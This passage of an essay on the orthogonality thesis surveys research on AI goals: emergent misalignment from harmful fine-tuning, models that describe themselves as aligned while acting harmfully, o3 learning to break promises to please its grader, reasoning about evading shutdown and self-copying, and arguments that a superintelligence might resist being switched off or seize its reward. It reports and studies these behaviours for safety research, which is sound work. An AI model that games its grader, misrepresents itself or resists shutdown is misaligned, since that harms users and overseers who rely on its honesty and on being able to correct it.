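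Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this is because their training method adjusts only certain parts of a network, and this model's unusual design left much of it untouched. The result may therefore not reflect a capable model's resistance to corruption. The table also shows no clear relationship between a model's size and its resistance, and each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

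Some of the lost ability probably comes from learning wrong answers rather than from becoming malicious. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B either on incorrect advice or on answers written as an evil adviser. The evil versions were strongly misaligned, but their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, hardly changed. Training on incorrect advice lowered the scores and produced almost no misalignment. That last result conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Nobody has established why, though GPT-4o is a more capable model and the training differed.

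### Does a villainous model have a villain's goal?

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the bad conduct inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, including one they named the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single one could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

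These interventions show that the features help cause the behaviour, but having a nasty character is different from having a goal. Someone who wanted people dead would choose words and actions that led to deaths, and would keep doing so when circumstances changed. A model that produces something horrible in one answer and sensible advice in the next isn't doing that.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models trained on harmful data describe themselves in a way that matches their behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, asked each version 350 questions ten times, and kept the worst answer to each. Three versions, trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice, gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions. When shown descriptions of a good AI and a bad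 one, they nearly always said they resembled the bad one. The other three, trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice, gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively, but said every time that they resembled the good one.

A model that lied about itself would give the same replies as those last three. But a preliminary look at the models' internal activity suggests that they represent harmful conduct and their self-descriptions separately, so training can change one and leave the other mostly unchanged. All six versions were also inconsistent, since each gave far fewer harmful answers in a single run than in the worst of ten runs. Different bad data had produced different characters, and none of them looks like an agent steadily pursuing a goal.

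Other researchers doubt that "character" is the right idea. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the effect by how models generalise from data, without using human-like terms. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code, but such quick recoveries largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for length.

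### A goal that nobody chose

A better test for a goal is to change what would achieve it and see whether the behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the goal of pleasing the grader. In training, a model that pursues high scores behaves like one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

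The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's conduct came to depend much more on what it had learned the grader would reward. Its written reasoning sometimes gave the expected reward as the reason for its choice.

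This resembles Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, in which the model still headed for the goal square after the researchers moved it, and is the strongest evidence in these studies that training gave a model a goal. The aim was odd and unintended, and it grew stronger during training meant to make the model more capable. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for higher scores shifted by 86 points towards whatever it predicted the grader would favour, compared with 33 for the original.

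Højmark and colleagues point out, though, that a model might seek a grader's approval either as a final goal or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, and their test can't distinguish the two. A model may also chase rewards in programming tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

If reinforcement learning gave models ambitious long-term goals, we would expect them to show more of the instrumental goals that Bostrom described. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for these in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training. They gave 16 versions the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown and copying oneself. The share of answers with that kind of reasoning was 25% after fine-tuning on example answers and 38% after further training on comparisons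 between answers. During the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the share reached 46% early on and then fell to 12% by the end. The two AI models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, so the 46% figure is uncertain. A model can also write about evading shutdown without trying to do it.

Results from models that can act are similar. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks and found that they rarely broke instructions in ways that would be useful for gaining or keeping power. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases. Rewarding a model for correct answers evidently doesn't have to make it seek power. That is reassuring about this kind of training, but Armstrong's argument requires only that some kind of training work.

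### Models with preferences that don't move them

Another approach is to ask models what they want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated each outcome's utility as uncertain, with an average μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the choices:

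P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the race between two projects. If x is worth one point more than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed such a cycle. When asked open-ended questions, these models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers surely never intended.

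The models' preferences also became more alike as their abilities grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models learned from much the same text. If so, the agreement is a result of the shared text rather than of greater intelligence, and it doesn't support the convergence claim. The preferences also included valuing lives in some countries ten times as much as lives in others, which a moral realist would hardly expect greater intelligence to lead to.

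A coherent ranking of outcomes isn't a goal unless it affects what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this in seven newer models. They fitted a ranking for each model, which correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges who didn't know the outcome's rank preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

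The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the researchers simply told them to try hard. The models also wrote worse when success would fund something generally harmful, perhaps because developers train them to avoid helping with harm. But the models' own rankings made no difference to how well they wrote. A paperclip maker that believes it will get a million paperclips for the best essay should write the best essay it can. These models didn't behave like that, so their stated preferences are weak evidence that they have goals.

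A model's stated choices can predict its behaviour when both concern the same thing. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put Qwen2.5-32B in situations where it had to either do something harmful or lose an assigned goal. Its one-word choice almost perfectly predicted the action it then took with a software tool. In longer simulations, it did less harm, mainly because it often never reached the decision. The goals came from instructions, not training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training can give a model a final goal.

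### Can training change one value at a time?

Armstrong's plan to turn a charity worker into a paperclip maker assumed that nothing else in the mind depended on the goal he replaced. Values aren't so separate in language models. Training a model on insecure code affects how it talks about humanity, and training it on documents about animals affects how it treats people.

One explanation is that the model's values were already linked before fine-tuning. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some models mix up moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, perhaps because people use the word "good" for all of them. Training a model to be bad in one way may then make it bad in others. The largest commercial models didn't show this confusion in their behaviour, so models may be able to learn from text without it.

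It's also hard to prevent the spread by adjusting the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow kind of data. They found no strong run that learned the data equally well and left the model better behaved elsewhere. This shows that changing the learning schedule, an obvious method, isn't enough, though other methods might work.

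Values seem to be only loosely linked, however, and which ones change together depends on the training data. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on eight questions commonly used to measure misalignment. In 68% of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 in at least one kind of bad behaviour. Averaged over all eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the common questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on one set of wrong answers in mathematics also scored zero on those questions but shifted deception by 0.31.

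This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a language model exactly one new goal. It partly supports Taylor's obliqueness thesis, because beliefs, skills and values can't be cleanly separated in these systems. But it gives much less support to the sixth consequence. A model that learned to harm people and became a flatterer as a side effect would still harm people. A side effect would put a goal out of reach only if it stopped the model from pursuing that goal or made the model hopelessly inefficient at it.

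The side effects also count against the hope that intelligence brings kindness. Harmful training led to other kinds of harmful conduct, despite the models' considerable knowledge of ethics. This spread from one behavior to others doesn't seem to be a general feature of learning systems. In the experiments on zero-shot reinforcement learning, the simulated bodies took on new goals without developing a bad character, because they received their goals as rewards and not as part of training on a large body of text.

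Making a language model care only about paperclips is harder than making it harmful, because human writing has many villains for it to imitate but hardly anyone who cares about paperclips above all else. None of these experiments tried to make a pure paperclip maker, which would require replacing or overriding nearly everything the model had learned to value.

### What happens above human level?

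The models in these experiments ranged from small open ones to large commercial ones such as GPT-4o and o3, but none was far more intelligent than people. The results are therefore compatible with the view that goals converge only in minds far more intelligent than ours. Armstrong thought that his thesis was most vulnerable at that level of intelligence.

The experiments also don't test the long reflection that critics expect to change an agent's goal. A moral realist predicts that a very intelligent machine would give up a worthless goal after thinking it through. None of these models had years to examine its values, or the power to rewrite itself if it judged them wrong. They mostly wrote short answers for an AI judge to grade. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in a single reply may be unable to keep up a harmful plan for a week.

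Fine-tuning experiments are also limited because they start with a model that is already capable. The model learned science and mathematics by predicting ordinary text, and acquired the bad aim later. These experiments show that a model can keep its abilities when its aim changes, but not that a system could reach superhuman ability while pursuing the bad aim from the start. The o3 experiment comes closer to showing this, because reward-seeking grew during the same training that built the model's skills. But wanting high scores is an unusually convenient goal for a system in training, because it pushes the model to learn whatever the grader rewards. A system that wanted only paperclips would have to recognize that learning now would lead to more paperclips later.

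## Who has to prove what, and what follows for AI

Nobody can yet experiment on a machine far more intelligent than people, so the dispute about what such machines would want still rests mostly on arguments. Each side tends to think the other has the burden of proof. How much a side has to prove depends on whether its claim is about every goal or only one.

### Every goal or only one

Let Can(G) mean that some efficient real-world algorithm could have G as its final goal. Call a goal harmful if a capable machine that pursued it would do terrible damage, whether the damage was the aim, as with killing, or a side effect, as with paperclips. Four claims that people often confuse then look quite different:

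| Claim | What it amounts to | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | Can(G) is true for every ordinary goal | One ordinary goal for which it is false |
| Denial of the thesis | Can(G) is false for at least one ordinary goal | A proof that it is true for all of them |
| Guarantee of safety | Can(G) is false for every harmful goal | One harmful goal for which it is true |
| Warning | Can(G) is true for at least one harmful goal, and there is reason to expect a machine with such a goal | A proof that no harmful goal is feasible, or good evidence that no such machine will appear |

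"Ordinary" leaves out contradictory goals and the other exceptions that Armstrong and Yudkowsky allow.

Suppose someone proved that no efficient algorithm could have the final goal of writing sonnets. The thesis would be false, since Armstrong accepts that one goal no such algorithm could have is enough to contradict it. But the proof would not make anyone safer, because it would not rule out algorithms whose goal is making paperclips or killing. A guarantee of safety would have to rule out every harmful goal, including ones nobody has thought of.

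The first half of a warning is much easier to establish. Even if 999 out of every 1,000 harmful goals were out of reach, the remaining one would be enough. The second half is harder because it depends on what people will build and how well they will control it, which the thesis doesn't cover. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft aptly called the thesis "both stronger and weaker than we need".

In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky tries to argue for the thesis from this difference between "some" and "every". If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds. The claim that some mind has a certain property therefore has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and the claim that no mind has it has as many chances to be false. He admits that this is an extremely generic argument, which would apply to any property.

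This is a good reply to someone who has met only human minds and assumes that all others are similar, but not to someone who has a reason to think a goal is impossible, because the chances aren't independent. All of those 2^1,000,000 minds would fail to make a number of apples both even and odd, for the same reason.

### Who should give an argument first?

The same commenter thought Armstrong had accepted a burden of proof that belonged to his opponents. By naming a thesis and defending it, people who worry about AI make it sound as if they have to prove it. But the commenter argued that nobody knows anything useful about which goals go with enormous power to achieve goals, so anyone who infers an agent's goals from its intelligence should have to explain the inference. Until they do, learning that an agent is superintelligent shouldn't change our expectations about what it wants. The commenter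 had in mind an argument, which they attributed to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a superintelligence wouldn't cover the universe with smiley faces because that would be stupid. Another reader doubted that this was a fair summary of Goertzel's views.

Armstrong had a similar purpose. He wrote at the top of the draft that the paper would succeed if it forced people who expect a clever AI to be moral to argue for that view instead of assuming it. But he also wrote that, until someone names a goal G and gives strong arguments that it is out of reach, we can treat the thesis as established in theory. That is too generous to his own side, because the absence of a counterexample is some evidence for a claim about every goal but doesn't prove it. Many computer scientists relied on the 3SUM assumption for years before Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in October 2026.

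Another commenter replied that a superintelligent agent comes at the end of a long technological development, paid for by people who want particular things, and so isn't a random sample from all possible minds. The commenter called this a "narrow socio-economic filter" and predicted that the goals of real systems would cluster around making profits and imitating or serving humans. Someone else added that an AI that reached adult human ability by absorbing human culture would also absorb our idea of which goals are stupid.

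The first commenter accepted the point about makers as the kind of specific argument that had been missing, so the two disagreed less than they seemed to. Suppose that half of all AI projects aim to build something helpful, and that these are three times as likely as the others to reach superintelligence because they attract more money. Learning that a project has succeeded then raises the chance that it was a helpful one from 50% to 75%. Intelligence would be evidence about goals in that world, but only because helpful projects attract more money, not because the machine's own reasoning led it to those goals.

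Bostrom had already allowed for predictions like these. He lists three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals or behavior. We may know what its designers intend, it may inherit motives from a human brain it copies, or it may have instrumental reasons that apply to almost any goal. The first works only on the condition that the designers can make the agent stably pursue what they intend, and the second is limited because copying or enhancing a mind can corrupt the motives it inherits. The first condition is a serious one, since training pushed OpenAI's o3 toward seeking its grader's approval, which OpenAI didn't intend. The commenter's forecast isn't very comforting in any case, because a machine whose final goal was profit would care about its customers only while they had money.

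Armstrong ended his draft with a similar view, which he called the Bayesian orthogonality thesis. He wrote that, as far as anyone knows now, if people could build superintelligent AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goal. He expected that as AI research advanced, we would learn which designs work and what their makers want, and the range of likely goals would shrink. Just before the first superintelligence is built, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed", because the AI would most likely have either the goals its designers wanted or some specific error.

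A commenter objected that a Bayesian works with probabilities, and that treating all goals as equally likely would clearly be wrong. Armstrong agreed to rewrite the section. He said he had meant that if rational beings are bound to discover the true morality but we have no idea what it is, then from our point of view the AI's goals could still be anything.

### Is a new AI like a new drug?

Under another of Armstrong's 2012 posts, a commenter called shrink argued that people who raise an alarm have to support it. Shrink said companies must show that a new drug is safe only because putting random chemicals into a well-evolved body does harm much more often than good. In shrink's view, no general rule requires the person who sees no wolf to prove there isn't one, "especially not when people screaming wolf get candy for doing so".

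Armstrong asked what method shrink would use instead, since people may have to decide about AI before the evidence is in. Shrink answered that our ancestors urgently needed rain, but that didn't make their rain-making rituals work. Shrink added that someone can point out that a ritual is useless without having to supply a working method, such as seeding clouds with silver iodide from an aeroplane. Shrink advised spending a long time studying AI and treating the question as a prediction about the next hundred years. When a third commenter asked Armstrong how he knew that a decision was urgent, Armstrong asked how anyone knew that it wasn't.

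Shrink is right that the rule for drugs depends on a track record, which superintelligent machines don't have. But the comparison is closer than shrink allowed. Drug companies don't choose chemicals at random either. Chemists design drugs to help patients, and regulators still demand trials because good intentions don't prevent side effects. It also makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because it profits from the drug and can best test it. All of this applies to AI developers too.

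The comparison with drugs is weaker in other ways. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but a superintelligence might resist being switched off, which is a reason to be stricter about AI. On the other hand, doctors can try a drug on a few volunteers at a low dose, and nobody knows how to run an equivalent trial of a machine that might behave well only while it is weak. Requiring developers to prove that a superintelligence is safe before they build it might therefore amount to a ban. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should argue openly for a ban.

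Neither side really needs a proof in order to decide what to do. A precaution that would remove a risk is worth taking if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the precaution. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.1%. The orthogonality thesis can't tell us what p is. It only rules out setting p to zero on the grounds that intelligence brings kindness with it.

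People still disagree about who has to prove their case. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the public positions of several well-known figures into separate claims. The investor Marc Andreessen treats the idea that AI could destroy humanity as extraordinary and highly improbable, and says that the arguments for it contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky, by contrast, describes a specific course of events in which an AI improves itself, escapes and kills everyone. Armstrong calls it extraordinary to claim that there are goals that real-world algorithms can't efficiently pursue. What seems extraordinary depends on what someone already believes, so calling a claim extraordinary can't settle who should have to prove their case.

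### From possible to probable

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, Wei Dai suspected that Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky meant the thesis as a claim about theoretical possibility, not practical feasibility. If so, he asked, did any AI researcher think that a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power still couldn't make AIs with a variety of goals? He noted that Pei Wang, whose definition of intelligence Armstrong borrows, didn't hold that view.

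Such people exist, but most of them are philosophers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to a Kantian tradition in which more rational agents understand morality better and are better able to act on it. Armstrong wrote mainly for philosophers and planned to address AI researchers later. A commenter warned him that an AI researcher who read the paper would agree that someone could build a bad agent if they tried, but still believe that their own approach would probably produce a benevolent one. The researcher might also conclude that Armstrong was attacking a straw man. Armstrong promised to add a disclaimer that the result was only partial.

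The bigger worry is that people defend the weak claim and then use a stronger one. The Effective Altruism Forum post that polled readers about the thesis distinguishes three claims: that an unfriendly AI is possible, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so that a friendly AI would be a fluke. The post says some people in its own community switch between these claims. It partly blames the original papers, though it doesn't say Bostrom or Armstrong meant to mislead anyone. For example, Armstrong says that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals, which could mean either that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that a very intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal.

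Taylor finds the same ambiguity in Bostrom's phrase "could in principle". An agent with a given goal and level of intelligence may exist in the mathematical sense even though other combinations are much more natural and likely. Geraschenko (2016), commenting on the Arbital page, complains that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch. He lists several arbitrarily powerful agents, including one with circular preferences and one that wants as much phlogiston as possible (a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off), and finds it surprisingly hard to say which of them the arguments for the thesis cover.

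A made-up example shows how much the slide can matter. Suppose the thesis is true and there are 1,000 possible goals, 990 of them harmful. If an AI were equally likely to have any of them, the chance of a harmful goal would be 99%. If developers managed to give it one of the ten good goals 95% of the time, the chance would be at most 5%.

Intelligence and good goals could also turn out to be closely linked in several ways without making the thesis false. Good goals may be no harder to build into a machine than bad ones, and most developers don't want to destroy the world. Copying or evolving something like a brain might be the only practical way to achieve high intelligence. Or a machine might be unable to predict how people treat one another unless it had some sense of responsibility itself.

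Defenders of the thesis can reply that it was only meant to show that we can't count on an AI being nice. Arbital draws just two practical conclusions from it, that we can build a nice AI and that we can also fail, in which case the AI won't automatically decide to be nice instead. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the thesis in a similarly modest way, to argue that being very good at reasoning about means doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or be averse to power. To predict a catastrophe, one also has to argue that such an AI would seek power and that a superhuman AI seeking power would be dangerous.

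This reply is correct, but it doesn't support the second half of the warning, and the usual support is disputed. That support is Bostrom's idea that agents with almost any final goal will want power and resources, which is supposed to explain why we should expect harm. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* acknowledges that nobody has found a satisfactory general way to state this idea formally, let alone prove it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the idea establishes a version strong enough for the argument about existential risk.

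A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that a warning with several steps needs each step to be reasonably probable. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. If each has an 80% chance, the total is about 33%. Even if the orthogonality thesis were certain, the total would still depend on the other steps.

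### Does the argument use two kinds of intelligence?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the thesis can't be a step in the argument at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites their paper as a rare case of scholars developing the sceptical side rigorously. They set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
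2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a goal that someone else has supplied. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

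Müller and Cannon doubt that both premises can be about general intelligence, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A person brought up to count grains of sand could realize there are better things to do. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that thought far better than we do could not do the same.

Müller and Cannon think that using instrumental intelligence for both doesn't work either. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is superhuman in this sense but threatens nobody, because it never considers anything outside the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the task it was given and realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by killing its opponents. They compare the difference to that between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order,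 and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list 14 thoughts it might have. People who warn about AI assume that the program could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They apparently also assume that it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that breaking a promise is worse than keeping it. Müller and Cannon call this line between the thoughts it could and couldn't have arbitrary.

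Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any mental ability that wouldn't be useful for some goal. Understanding people, ethics and its own situation would help a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, so it could have every ability that Müller and Cannon call general and use them all for that goal.

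His answer to the list of thoughts depends on what "accessible" means. If it means that the machine can consider the thought, then all 14 are accessible, because a superintelligence can consider anything that we can. If it means that the machine can come to believe the thought, then greater intelligence may make some thoughts less accessible. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program that measures value purely in games won, the statement that killing everyone has negative utility is false if the number of wins stays the same, and good reasoning would lead the program to reject it.

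The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its final goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply making paperclips. He makes an exception for bargains like those he, Miller and Yampolskiy described, in which the machine gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

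Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he is defending. That assumption would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true in the right form: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and if it holds, the paperclip maker will give up its goal.

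He is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and argues that we should therefore give it a probability. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that it is true should put the risk at 10%. The hope of moral machines has halved the risk without removing it. (These numbers are only an illustration, though in 2021 Häggström put the overall risk from AI in the next hundred years at somewhere around 10%.)

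The risk might not be zero even if the Tall Order is true. Häggström recalls Bostrom considering what would follow if the true morality required creating as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on it would rearrange all matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine converts almost the whole accessible universe and leaves us the Milky Way.

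Häggström has the stronger argument. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. That shows that some general intelligences do so, but their argument requires that every sufficiently powerful one would, and would end up with safe goals. They are right, though, that a machine able to threaten us must be able to think far outside its assigned task, so it is a mistake to assume that its goal is fixed like a chess program's. They also accept that badly designed or badly used AI could do enormous damage without being superintelligent in their general sense. They end by saying that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

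### What follows if the thesis is false

People usually deny the thesis because they find the denial reassuring. But in April 2012 Armstrong pointed out that if every superintelligence inevitably arrives at the true morality, its creators can do nothing to prevent that, so the superintelligence is uncontrollable. As he explains in the draft, creators with immoral goals would program their AI not to care about morality and would use every trick they knew to keep its goals from drifting. The denial requires every one of these attempts to fail.

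A commenter, JGWeissman, answered that people who expect this convergence already accept that the machine would be uncontrollable, and approve of whatever it would do. Armstrong said he was aiming at moral realists who doubt that AI could be very powerful. He knew quite a few philosophers who believed both that a superintelligence would become moral and that people could control it, but he wouldn't name them. His argument works against those philosophers, since they can't consistently hold both beliefs, but anyone happy to hand the world over to a wiser being can dismiss it.

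Even someone like that might want some control for a while. Another commenter, Eugine_Nier, noted that the machine could destroy the Earth before it reached the true morality. It might also never get there if morality comes from many agents dealing with one another and one machine has overpowered the others. A third commenter argued that a system's makers can influence its route even if its destination is certain, just as engineers can redirect a river that will reach the sea whatever they do. So "uncontrollable" is a little too strong, because strictly it applies only to the machine's eventual goal.

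As one reader suggested, a paperclip maker might stop improving itself just before it became intelligent enough for the change to happen, though it would have to know where that threshold was. It could still be far more capable than any human.

Christiano thinks that most plausible ways for the thesis to fail would be "bad news, perhaps very bad news". The thesis covers good goals as well as bad ones, and Yudkowsky relies on it when he says that a nice AI is possible. Christiano thinks that if it fails, human values are much more likely than paperclips to be a goal that AI can't pursue. If, as he suspects, powerful systems can pursue only something like internal reinforcement, nobody could build a superintelligence that cared about people for their own sake. At best, people could reward one for treating them well, which would give it a reason to take control of the reward.

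Christiano doesn't explain why algorithms would be more likely to fail at efficiently pursuing human values than at making paperclips. One possible reason is that the number of paperclips in a warehouse is close to something a sensor can measure, while no sensor measures whether people's lives are going well. A machine whose goal concerned only its inputs might therefore still make a great many paperclips.

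The thesis could also be only partly false. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an AI's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects, until it settles. If the thesis is true, the AI can end up with almost any goal, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, it can end up with only one. But there might instead be a few dozen stable goals. Developers would then have to find out which of these people could live with, and give the AI a starting goal close enough to one of the acceptable goals that it would settle there. If people couldn't live with any of them, the only safe course would be not to build the AI.

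Christiano didn't think his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the thesis was especially important. But he said it might make him more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI, and that what optimism he had came from his faith in humanity and in the people working on the problem.
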